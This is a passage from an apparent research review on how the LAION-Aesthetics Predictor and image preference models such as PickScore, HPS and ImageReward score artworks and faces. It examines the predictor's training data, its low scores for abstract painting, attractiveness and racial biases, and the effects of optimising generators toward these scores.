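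The 14% could be too low an estimate of the role of ease. If sparsity's correlation with felt ease was only 0.6, the highest that integration reached, and if sparsity predicted beauty only through felt ease, then felt ease would explain about 39% of the variance in beauty scores (0.14 / 0.36). The 14% could also be too high, because each painting's score is an average over many raters, which removes personal taste. If shared taste made up half of the variance in individual ratings, sparsity would explain only 7% of the variance in those ratings. The 14% also draws on layers with negative weights, where people found the less efficiently coded paintings more beautiful, the opposite of what fluency theory predicted.

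## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on art collections and edited photographs

How easily people process a picture explains only part of how beautiful they find it. A model trained to predict their ratings could depend on ease of processing more or less than the ratings themselves do. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a good test case because its code and training data are public. LAION is a non-profit founded in 2021 to build open datasets and models.

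### How Schuhmann made the predictor

Schuhmann's *LAION-AESTHETICS* (2022) describes two versions of the predictor. He fitted the first to 5,000 rated AI-generated images and the second, which later studies examine, to three collections of images that people had rated from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, an audit by Jordan Taylor and four colleagues, traces the history of these collections through web pages, code and an unlisted video. The figures below come from that audit. Schuhmann's own figures differ in places, and he mentions only 15,000 logos.

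| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Kind of image | Contest photographs | AI-generated pictures | Logos from the web |
| Raters | Members of a photography website | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The Simulacra images came from a chat bot that turned volunteers' prompts into images and let them rate the results. In *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, Biderman reports more than 238,000 images but only about 176,000 ratings, so many of the images had no rating to train on. Schuhmann added the logos to help the predictor judge images that contain text.

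The predictor's developer averaged the ratings of each image and included each collection once. An image with a single rating therefore counted as much as one with 210, and one Simulacra rating had about 175 times the influence of one AVA vote. Fifty volunteers supplied 87% of the Simulacra ratings, so roughly 30% of the scores the predictor learned to reproduce mostly reflected those volunteers' taste. The Simulacra documentation warns that the raters were largely Western AI developers and hobbyists whose taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

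IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* lists five layers of weights in the head that turns a CLIP vector into a score. Most networks have a non-linear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, but this code has none. Five layers can therefore do no more than one, and the score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the picture's CLIP vector, plus a constant. The code also scales every vector to the same length, so the score depends only on how closely the vector points in one particular direction. If CLIP encodes "mostly empty" as a direction of its own, emptiness adds or subtracts the same amount in every picture. The head can't raise the score for emptiness in a colour-field painting and lower it for emptiness in a holiday snapshot unless CLIP already encodes the two kinds of emptiness differently.

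Schuhmann also tried heads with non-linear functions, which had slightly lower errors on the ratings. He chose the linear one because its rankings of web images looked best to him. In the video he says he also chose the mix of datasets by taste. His taste probably shifted the scores less than the choice of raters did, because the rejected heads fitted the ratings about equally well. Still, the predictor is not simply the best available summary of what the raters liked.

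Schuhmann soon used the predictor to score the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions, and published subsets above various thresholds. About 600 million images, roughly a quarter of the total, scored 5 or more and were used in training the first version of Stable Diffusion. Only 625,000, about one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more. Researchers often treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image.

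### What AVA's averages leave out

*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012), the largest collection, contains far more information than the predictor received. Its votes come from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter pictures in themed contests and score one another's entries. Each picture has between 78 and 549 votes, enough to show how much voters disagreed about it.

Murray and colleagues found that, among pictures with similar average scores, those that divided voters tended to be unconventional in style or subject, while the rest tended to be conventional. One photograph, entered in a contest called "Faceless", averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27. If its votes followed a bell curve, as the votes for most pictures in AVA roughly do, about a third of the voters gave it 7 or more and another third gave it 4 or less. Some comments called it funny, and others may have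 found it rude. Murray and colleagues looked through examples and did not measure unconventionality, but their finding is plausible.

Murray and colleagues found unconventional pictures at both high and low averages, so averaging doesn't automatically lower their scores. But a very high average requires agreement. A picture that half the voters give 9 and the other half 4 averages 6.5, less than a picture that everybody gives 7. Disagreement should affect abstract work most. *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* (Sidhu, McDougall and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Vessel and Rubin in which people agreed less about the beauty of abstract images than about that of representational ones, which show recognisable things. When people disagree, averages bunch towards the middle of the scale, so an abstract picture with many admirers can still get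 a mediocre score.

The averages also omit the contest each picture was entered in. DPChallenge members judge a picture as a response to the contest's theme. The contests with the lowest averages included "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82), whereas "Skyscape" averaged 5.64. A predictor trained only on pooled averages may learn to give gloomy subjects lower scores, even when they are photographed well. Its scores would then reflect something other than processing fluency, but that would be little evidence of good taste.

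The voters do seem to have cared about craft. In *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (2014), Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin found that 77% of nearly three million comments on the pictures contained at least one technical word, such as "exposure", "lighting" or "texture". Good exposure makes a picture easier to see, but photographers may also admire the skill for its own sake, and an average vote doesn't show which reason was behind it.

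### Scores for museum pieces and paintings

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose paintings date mostly from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The predictor's only information about artist, date or reputation was what CLIP could recognise in the image.

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The prints were mainly landscapes by Hokusai and Hiroshige. Of the museum's departments, European Paintings had the highest median score (5.73) and Greek and Roman Art the lowest (4.29). No work in the African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian collections reached 6.5.

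Taylor and colleagues attribute these results to a Western taste, which is likely given where the ratings came from. But the departments also hold different kinds of object. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts is as Western as European Paintings, yet its median score was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for African, ancient American and Oceanian art, and only one of its 37,709 images reached 6.5. Much of the gap between departments may therefore reflect the difference between flat pictures and photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues also suggest.

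WikiArt is mostly paintings, so it gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows some of its genres, then styles, then artists.

| Group | Works | Median score | At 6 or more | At 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 2,151 | 539 |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 5,616 | 693 |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 4,637 | 505 |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 117 | 3 |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0 |
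| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4,898 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 4,155 | 634 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 210 | 12 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 7 | 0 |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 214 | 208 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 65 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 20 | 0 |

None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, while almost half the cityscapes did. Cortès painted Paris streets, and nearly all his pictures passed the 6.5 threshold. So did 168 of 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, another painter of French street scenes. If all their pictures count as cityscapes, the two painters account for about 70% of the cityscapes at 6.5 or more. Without them, the share of cityscapes at that level would drop from 12% to about 4%, the same as for landscapes. The highest scores therefore have more to do with one narrow manner of painting cities than with cities in general.

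A low score for abstract art may accurately reflect what people like. Sidhu and colleagues had 598 students, few of them art experts, rate 240 abstract and 240 representational paintings on nine-point scales. The students who rated beauty gave the abstract paintings an average of 4.14 and the representational ones 4.99. Others rated how much they liked the paintings, which is closer to what the predictor is meant to estimate, and the gap was much smaller, with averages of 4.62 and 4.85.

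The predictor separates the two kinds of painting more sharply than these students did. About 35% of WikiArt's landscapes scored 6 or more, but none of the abstract paintings did. If the students' ratings followed bell curves, about 22% of the abstract paintings reached the minimum liking score of the top 35% of representational paintings. The equivalent figure for beauty is about 11%.

The paintings were different, so the comparison is rough, but there is good reason to expect such a result. A predictor that can't tell good abstract paintings from bad ones keeps its errors small by scoring them all near the average for abstract paintings, so it scores the good ones lower than people would. An imperfect predictor's scores can therefore depend more on the kind of picture, and less on the merits of the particular picture, than the human ratings it learned from.

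The predictor's scores also vary with a picture's subject. Among the images that LAION collected from the web, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to score 6.5 or more, and those with captions mentioning men were less likely. Taylor and colleagues also examined a random sample from all three sources. Of the 27 images that scored 6.5 or more, 11 showed landscapes or nature, 9 showed cities and 7 showed people. Half of the 40 images that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects.

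### Changing the lightness of a face

Paintings by Cortès and Picasso differ in many ways at once, so an editing test is more informative about any single property. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used one to find out whether the LAION predictor and three preference models (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2) score people higher for lighter or darker skin. The preference models need a prompt, so Xu gave them the neutral prompt "a photo".

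Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and made six edited copies of each, changing only the lightness of the skin. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 100, the copies were 5, 10 and 15 points darker and lighter than the original. With the originals, this made 1,470 pictures. If a model is biased towards lighter skin, its score should rise steadily from the darkest version of a face to the lightest.

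The LAION predictor and PickScore instead gave their highest scores at or near the original image and lower scores to versions edited in either direction. Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning a preference for the unaltered image. The LAION predictor's scores also tilted slightly towards lighter skin.

To test whether the effect depended on skin, Xu made three other kinds of edit to the same photographs. The first shifted the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amounts, the second rotated the hues of the whole picture, and the third blurred the whole picture. The table shows the average drop in each model's score across photographs. A negative number means the edited pictures scored higher.

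| Edit | LAION predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.012 | −0.0008 |
| Lightness outside the skin | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.010 | −0.0020 |
| Hue | 0.032 | 0.095 | −0.040 | −0.0039 |
| Blur | 0.436 | −0.354 | 0.162 | −0.0132 |

Changing the background lowered scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore about as much as changing the skin did, so the drop isn't specific to skin. The LAION predictor's drop was also small, a sixth of the drop caused by blur and less than a tenth of the gap between its median scores for landscapes and abstract paintings on WikiArt.

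ImageReward and HPSv2 do not show a preference for the original pictures. ImageReward's figures for the two lightness edits are too close to zero to be meaningful, and it scored pictures with rotated hues higher than the originals. HPSv2 scored all four kinds of edited picture slightly higher than the originals. Xu regards this difference as negligible, but HPSv2's scores vary within a much narrower range than the LAION predictor's, so a small difference may still be a sizeable effect.

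"Fidelity" is a slightly misleading word here, because the LAION predictor scores each picture without comparing it to an original. An edited picture can only lose points for something visible in it. Since the predictor's head is linear, the fall in score for both lightened and darkened skin must come from CLIP. Both edits must move CLIP's vector away from the high-scoring direction, which suggests that the vector encodes something they have in common.

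One likely explanation is a mismatch between the face and its surroundings. Lightening the skin by 10 points and darkening everything else by 10 points produce the same mismatch, so the background edit can't rule this out. Changing the lightness of the whole picture would have been a useful check. The hue edit changes the whole picture and still lowered the LAION predictor's score, though by less than half as much as the skin edit. This suggests that a mismatch is only part of the explanation.

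Visible damage to an image also affects its score. In another experiment, Xu stretched and squeezed the torsos of people in generated images, and the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward again scored the original highest. But the scores tended to fall as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and were almost uncorrelated with the measured width of the body (0.004).

### Why generated faces gave a different answer

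Xu had first run the skin edit on 54 faces generated by SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. On these faces, the LAION predictor's score rose as the skin got darker and fell as it got lighter, with no peak at the original. When Xu repeatedly took the highest-scoring of four candidates, the selected skin was on average 26 degrees darker than a random choice on a scale that dermatologists use, a difference of about one skin type out of six. On real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

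The generated faces alone would have suggested that the predictor strongly favours dark skin. Xu attributes the difference to SDXL, which also changes the light and composition when it changes someone's skin tone. Picking the best of four images then amplifies any small advantage this gives.

That explains why comparisons between different generated faces can mislead, but it doesn't fully explain the edits. Xu compared each edited face with its own original, which had the same composition, and the darker version still scored higher. SDXL may tend to make skin too bright for the scene. If so, darkening it would bring the picture closer to an ordinary photograph and raise the score, while lightening it would do the opposite. A real photograph is already ordinary, so either change would make it less ordinary. Xu didn't test this idea. The 54 faces also came from only three scenes and three random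 starting points, so they may share quirks that other SDXL faces lack.

The other models show no common pattern. PickScore favoured the original for both generated and real faces, but about three times as strongly for generated ones. With HPSv2, picking the best of four made the skin 14 degrees darker for generated faces and 4 degrees lighter for real ones. ImageReward showed no clear shift for either. The results of any editing test that uses generated pictures may therefore depend on the generator as much as on the score.

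### Simplicity, typicality, photorealism or training data

Simplicity explains these results badly. Some abstract paintings are nearly bare, and if bareness raised the score much, at least a few of the 4,968 should have reached 6, but none did. Museums usually take simple pictures of vases and helmets, with each object alone against a plain backdrop, yet pictures from the departments full of such objects scored low. Blurring a photograph removes detail, and it lowered the LAION predictor's score more than any other edit. People did not favour simplicity either. In the ratings that Sidhu and colleagues collected, paintings that seemed more complex also tended to seem more beautiful, with correlations of 0.79 for representational paintings and 0.30 for abstract ones. Neither audit measured compressibility, so simplicity could still raise the score slightly among otherwise similar pictures.

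PickScore may be different, since its scores rose with strong blur, much as blurring raised the likelihood of pictures under the diffusion models that Karczewski and colleagues studied. One edit to one set of faces is not enough to show that PickScore rewards simplicity, but it shows that the four models aren't interchangeable.

Typicality explains more of the scores. Streets, faces and mountain views are familiar subjects, which abstract paintings lack. Editing a photograph in either direction makes it look slightly less typical. Dalí's low scores also make sense, because many of his paintings show impossible things with great precision.

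But the highest-scoring pictures are typical of what people make to be admired, not of the web as a whole. Product photographs and stock images are among the most common pictures on the web, and Taylor and colleagues found that shops and stock-photo agencies supplied many of the images scoring 4.5 or more. Among the images scoring 6.5 or more, a larger share came from websites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. A preference for the most familiar pictures would not produce this shift toward artists' websites.

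Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism", noting that most of its training images were photographs. Xu takes the editing results as independent support. The photorealism description fits the low scores for Cubism and abstract painting, but several of the audit's own results fit it poorly. The museum's photographs had a median score of 5.40, against 5.73 for its European paintings, and only 15 of the 6,685 photographs reached 6.5. Many are probably old and monochrome, so perhaps the score measures resemblance to a modern colour photograph. Even that doesn't easily explain why Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushstrokes, scored as high as Realist ones, or why a third of the museum's best-scoring images were Japanese prints with outlines and flat areas of colour.

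The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes Baidu's image generator and aesthetic model, provides further evidence against photorealism. It claims that the LAION predictor scores AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots too highly, but gives only a few examples. Baidu's team also had people trained in art, design or photography rank 1,000 varied images. The LAION predictor's rank correlation with these judgements was 0.29, against 0.74 for Baidu's model, which learned from rankings made in the same way. A correlation of 0.29 is low for a predictor that researchers use as a general measure of beauty, though it may partly reflect a difference in taste between these trained raters and the people who rated LAION's images.

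A high score for anime is easier to explain by the training data. A third of the training images were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, and most of the rest were contest photographs. If this explanation is right, the score rises with an image's resemblance to the pictures that raters liked in those two sets, not with its typicality. The training data did include abstract photographs, since "abstract" is the seventh most common subject tag in AVA, but these are not much like abstract paintings.

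The three explanations predict the same thing for most of the pictures in the audit. A painting of a Paris street has a typical subject, looks fairly realistic and resembles a good contest photograph, while an abstract painting has none of these properties. Separating typicality from photorealism would require scoring pictures that have one without the other.

| Picture | Score if typicality matters | Score if photorealism matters |
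|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an ordinary street | High | High |
| The same street in a familiar cartoon style | High | Low |
| Photograph of a strange object from an odd angle | Low | High |
| Abstract painting | Low | Low |

Only the middle two rows can distinguish between them. A researcher would need to match the pictures for sharpness and colour and use a measure of typicality that does not come from CLIP, such as people's ratings of how typical each picture is of its kind.

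Changing the ratings while keeping CLIP the same would test the role of the training data. Schuhmann's first version is an easy place to start, because it is public and he trained it only on AI-generated pictures. If it also ranks Cortès near the top and abstract paintings at the bottom, AVA's photographs are not the cause. The next step would be fitting a new head to the ratings of people who love abstract art, such as the 15% of online raters whom Iigaya and colleagues identified. If abstract paintings then scored well, CLIP would evidently have the information to tell them apart, and their low scores would come from the choice of raters.

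Neither test measures processing fluency directly. The paintings in the study by Lin and colleagues already have fluency ratings, so they would allow a direct test, but nobody seems to have run the LAION predictor on them. If the fluency ratings predicted its scores much better than they predict people's ratings of beauty, the predictor would depend on fluency more than people do.

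## Facial attractiveness in image preference models

Faces make it easier to tell whether a learned score follows typicality, because software can compute an average face, while it is hard to say what an average painting would look like. People find these average faces attractive. According to the research reviewed in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), people also broadly agree about which faces are attractive, particularly at the extremes. If preference models reward typicality and little else, the faces that score highest should be close to the average.

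### Average faces

In this research, an average face is a mathematical blend of many faces, not a face of middling looks. Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, blended photographs of men and of women and asked adults to rate the blends and the originals. The adults found the blends more attractive than almost all of the originals, and blends of more faces were more attractive. *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (1996) reports a similar result from a program that draws caricatures. Faces became more attractive as they approached the average, and caricatures, which exaggerate a face's distinctive features, were not attractive.

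One explanation for the appeal of average faces is that they are a sign of health and therefore of a good mate. In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) doubted this because averageness is only weakly related to health and people also prefer typical dogs, birds, cars and watches. They tested ease of processing instead, using patterns of dots. Students learned two categories of pattern, each made by randomly moving the dots of a prototype they didn't see while learning. They then rated new patterns for attractiveness and sorted them into the two categories as fast as they could.

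Patterns closer to the prototype were more attractive (a correlation of 0.37) and quicker to sort (0.45). Controlling for sorting speed reduced the correlation between closeness and attractiveness to 0.20. In a second experiment, where the prototypes were a square and a diamond, the same control reduced it from 0.80 to 0.62. So ease of processing explained some of the appeal of typical patterns but left much of it unexplained, especially for the familiar shapes. Sorting speed is a rough measure of ease, so a better measure might have explained more.

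*From likely to likable* (Ryali, Goffin and colleagues, 2020) connects typicality with efficient coding. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions and rare things long ones, as Morse code does by using a single dot for the letter E. Typical faces should therefore have shorter descriptions than unusual ones, and Ryali and colleagues propose that the more typical a face is, the more people like it.

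How typical a face is depends on the category it is compared with. A blend of male and female faces may be close to the average of all faces but far from the average male or female face. Ryali and Yu, in *Beauty-in-averageness and its contextual modulations*, note that the preference for blends can shrink or reverse when a blend mixes races or genders, or when viewers recognise the original faces. A fair test of typicality therefore has to compare each face with the average of its own group.

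### Measuring ease with an autoencoder

López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, made such a test with variational autoencoders. A network of this kind compresses a face into a short code, here 128 numbers, and then rebuilds the face from the code. A face can be difficult for the network in two ways. The rebuilt face may differ from the original (reconstruction error), or the code may be an unusual or very precise one (coding cost). Training minimises the sum of the two:

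difficulty = reconstruction error + coding cost.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) in the title is the negative of this sum, so an easy face has a high ELBO.

Reconstruction error is half the squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt face, averaged over several samples of the code. To calculate coding cost, the network describes each of the 128 numbers by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cost of each number depends on how far that curve is from a standard one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

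cost = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

If σ is 0.5, for example, the code length is 0.32 when μ is 0 and 2.32 when μ is 2. An unusual face therefore needs a longer code than a face whose numbers are mostly near 0.

López and Triesch trained 12 networks, three on each of four collections of face photographs, without any attractiveness ratings. They then ran the networks on 597 photographs of people with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database. An average of about 25 people had rated the attractiveness of each photograph from 1 to 7. López and Triesch compared faces only within eight groups defined by gender and ethnicity, so differences between the groups could not produce the results.

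| Predictor of attractiveness | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ease (low error plus low coding cost) | 0.25 to 0.31 | 6% to 10% |
| Closeness to the group's average face shape | 0.27 | 7% |
| Closeness to the group's average code | 0.28 to 0.32 | 8% to 10% |
| A direction fitted to the ratings | 0.53 to 0.54 | 28% to 29% |
| The fitted direction and both kinds of closeness | 0.55 to 0.57 | 30% to 32% |

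Ease and typicality each explain at most a tenth of the variance. The fitted direction, a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in a face's code, explains almost three times as much. But it has an advantage, because López and Triesch chose its weights to match the ratings, whereas ease and typicality use no ratings. They tested the direction on faces left out of the fitting, so memorising particular faces could not have helped, but information about what raters like still could. Dibot and colleagues also fitted weights, one for each layer, which may explain why sparsity predicted more (25% and 28%) in the face photographs they analysed.

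The comparison is therefore unfair to processing ease, but the direction's success counts against a pure typicality account. If attractiveness depended only on closeness to the average, and faces were spread evenly around it, two faces equally far from the average on opposite sides would be equally attractive, and no direction would predict the ratings. A direction can predict them only if faces on one side tend to be more attractive, so the most attractive faces are probably some way to one side of the average. *Computational modeling of the perceived facial typicality and attractiveness* (Trujillo, 2026) cites earlier modelling of young white women's faces that supports this and suggests that people compare a face with an ideal, which need not be the average.

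The direction also carried over to a second network trained on different photographs. When López and Triesch fitted it in the first network and used it in the second, its correlation with attractiveness fell only from 0.53 to 0.52.

They put more weight on another result. When they plotted each face by its reconstruction error and coding cost, attractiveness and ease increased in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.905 and 0.997, where 1 means that they coincide. These values are less impressive than they sound because attractive faces had both lower error and lower cost. Both directions therefore had to lie in the same quarter of the plot, and two directions picked at random from one quarter have an average cosine of 0.81.

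The measure of ease also mixes simplicity with typicality. Coding cost is close to typicality, but reconstruction error probably also depends on fine detail, because 128 numbers are too few to record every wrinkle, freckle and hair. A face with smooth skin would then count as easy even if it were untypical. Low error predicted attractiveness better (0.26 to 0.30) than low coding cost did (0.12 to 0.26), but some of that may be a preference for youth, since each group included people of different ages.

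People respond to much in a face that the networks do not capture. The raters had also judged how trustworthy, happy, feminine or threatening each face looked. These judgements predicted 50% of the variance in attractiveness but only 7% of the variance in ease of encoding. Measurements such as the distance between the eyes predicted about a quarter of the variance in each. The 50% is probably too high, because people who like a face tend to judge it favourably in every respect. Even so, looking happy or trustworthy seems to make a face more attractive without making it much easier for the networks to encode.

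### When people rank images of faces

In a study of 47 people recruited online, Mannering and colleagues found that people rank images of attractive faces higher. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces and then rated every face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real celebrities. Comparing only those two removes most differences in image quality.

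Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the rest by "aesthetic preference". Both groups tended to favour the photograph of the face they found more attractive (p = 0.002 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). This tendency was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.03 for the difference). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have rated a face highly because they had already put it first.

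Faces that participants called familiar did not rank significantly higher. Fluency theory would predict at least a small effect, because familiar things are easier to process. But the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. The photographs were also of celebrities, so familiarity ratings may reflect whether participants recognised an actor rather than how easily they processed the face.

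The same bias could affect leaderboards. LMArena, a website that ranks image generators, shows users two images, asks which they prefer, and converts their choices into Elo ratings. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, AI-generated faces and real photographs.

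| Teams | Average attractiveness (0 to 100) | Final Elo ratings | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive AI faces against less attractive real ones | 68 and 34 | 1562 and 1438 | 67% for AI faces |
| Attractive real faces against less attractive AI ones | 64 and 54 | 1506 and 1494 | 52% for real faces |

The real photographs lost heavily when their faces were less attractive. The two simulations can't show how much realism affected the results, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points in one and only 10 in the other. Mannering and colleagues also selected the pairs for their attractiveness, so the simulation shows how a leaderboard could go wrong, not how far LMArena's has. But developers can exploit such a weakness, deliberately or not, by training on human preferences. At least ten of the 18 generators on LMArena's open-weight leaderboard in August 2026 had been through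 some training of this kind.

### Scores for edited and real faces

Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity photographs with a network that can strengthen or weaken one labelled attribute of a face at a time. They edited each photograph for 40 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "attractive", at four strengths each, which made 16,000 images. They scored the images with five preference models, the LAION predictor and CLIP, using the prompt "a photo of a face" where a model needed one. The table gives the correlation between edit strength and score.

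| Model | "Attractive" edit | Two of the other strongest correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
| LAION predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
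| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

Four of the five preference models responded to the "attractive" edit at least as strongly as to any other. Several of them build on CLIP, which didn't show this pattern, so they probably learned it from human choices. The LAION predictor learned from images that people had rated, although Mannering and colleagues also use it as a control without human preferences. Its result therefore shows that training on human ratings does not always produce the bias.

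The instructions to raters may explain why ImageReward is less biased. Its developers asked raters to judge images on fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the text, while PickScore was trained on data from Pick-a-Pic, where users were asked to click the image they personally preferred. The bias also depends on the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues replaced the generic prompt with a description of each image, the correlation with attractiveness disappeared for ImageReward and generally weakened but persisted for the other models.

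It is less clear what the "attractive" edit changes. The label comes from annotators who marked celebrity photographs as attractive or not, and the editing network learned whatever distinguished the two sets. The edit may therefore also make a face younger, slimmer and better groomed, and remove flaws from the image itself. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

They therefore checked unedited photographs, using only HPSv3 because the other preference models were trained on generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two collections, one of celebrities and one with ratings from 1 to 5. They also predicted the celebrities' scores from all 40 attributes, using a method that drops the less useful ones as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next two, "wearing hat" and "oval face", remained only up to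 0.25.

In 50,000 faces from five newer and older generators, scored with the prompts that produced them, the correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for the four most biased preference models. The highest of these corresponds to 12% of the variance, so attractiveness accounts for a modest part of the differences in score between ordinary images. The correlations in the editing test are higher because the edits changed little else. But a modest preference can still have a large effect when someone searches for the highest-scoring face.

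### Faces after optimisation

Mannering and colleagues ran that search with a method called ReNO. An image generator starts from random noise, and ReNO adjusts the noise step by step to raise the image's score, leaving the generator unchanged. They gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 as the score. For PixArt-α, 20 steps raised the average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a network trained on human labels. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, although the images no longer matched the prompt.

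In a smaller run with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male, according to a classifier. Almost all the faces that changed age group became younger, and many moved into the group aged 16 to 24. All the faces were white at the start and stayed white. Training a face generator on PickScore also made its faces younger and more feminine, and it often turned non-white faces into white ones.

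Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied such demographic changes in more detail, also with ReNO. They first searched for noise that made a generator produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", which mentions neither race nor gender. They then adjusted the noise to raise a score. White people in the images almost always stayed white, but with HPS, 89% of the people who were not white at the start became white. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP.

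Noise that produces a minority doctor is unusual, so almost any change to it might return the generator to the kind of doctor it normally produces. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran a useful check in which they adjusted the noise to lower the score instead, and people who were not white mostly stayed that way. The convergence therefore depends on the score and is not just a side effect of changing the noise. Their method of classifying people is weaker. It compares each image's CLIP vector with the average vectors of eight groups of real faces, and since HPS is itself a version of CLIP, optimisation may shift these vectors more than it changes the visible face.

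Their gender results differ from those of Mannering and colleagues. More than 39% of the women became men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP. So the shift towards femininity occurs with some scores and prompts, not with preference models in general. The editing test fits this, since both models scored faces with necklaces lower and faces with bushy eyebrows higher.

Maximising PickScore instead increased the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, by 19 percentage points in images of women and 7 in images of men. Nudity has little to do with how simple or typical an image is when the prompt is about somebody holding a phone.

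Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared scores for sets of faces that differed mainly in race or gender. When prompts named an occupation, scores tended to favour men's faces for male-dominated jobs and women's faces for female-dominated jobs, in line with US employment statistics. This is good evidence that the scores follow typicality, in this case for the prompt. But men's faces still scored higher in a substantial number of jobs with a female majority, and the reverse did not happen in jobs with a male majority.

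HPS and ImageReward ranked white faces highest and Asian faces lowest on average, even for prompts such as "dishonest". Skin lightness alone is unlikely to be the reason, as ImageReward showed no clear preference for lighter or darker skin in Xu's edits. White faces may be the most common in the images these models learned from. If so, the ranking would also reflect typicality, but relative to an unbalanced set of images rather than to people in the world or to each face's own group.

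### Generated people and photographs

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) measured how attractive generated people are in ordinary use, rather than after optimisation. They gave 27 generators prompts that never mentioned looks, such as a request for a Nigerian female doctor. In the main comparison with photographs, 550 Americans rated the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and real faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated faces averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. On two automated measures, 23% of all the generated faces and 37% of those from prompts for women scored above the median professional fashion model.

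Training on preferences is a plausible cause, but so is averaging. A generator that makes faces close to the average of its training photographs would produce attractive people without any reward model, for the same reason that Langlois and Roggman's blends were attractive. Alvero and colleagues can't separate the causes, because the generators also differ in training data, filtering and design. Mannering and colleagues provide better evidence. They started with a fixed generator, trained it on a preference score and saw predicted attractiveness rise.

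Averaging does not easily explain the racial differences. Faces generated from prompts for white people scored higher on the automated measures than faces from prompts for Black people. On the two main measures, the gap was 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs. Adjusting for apparent age, skin lightness, fullness of the face, blur and 38 other attributes, including hair and makeup, left 77% of the generated gap on one measure and 99% on the other. If generators simply averaged the faces of each group, both groups should gain in attractiveness, but the white faces gained considerably more.

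The automated measures agree only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), and one was trained on ratings that people in China gave to Asian and white faces, so their scores for Black faces are less reliable. But a constant bias of that sort would affect photographs and generated faces alike, so it can't explain why the gap widened.

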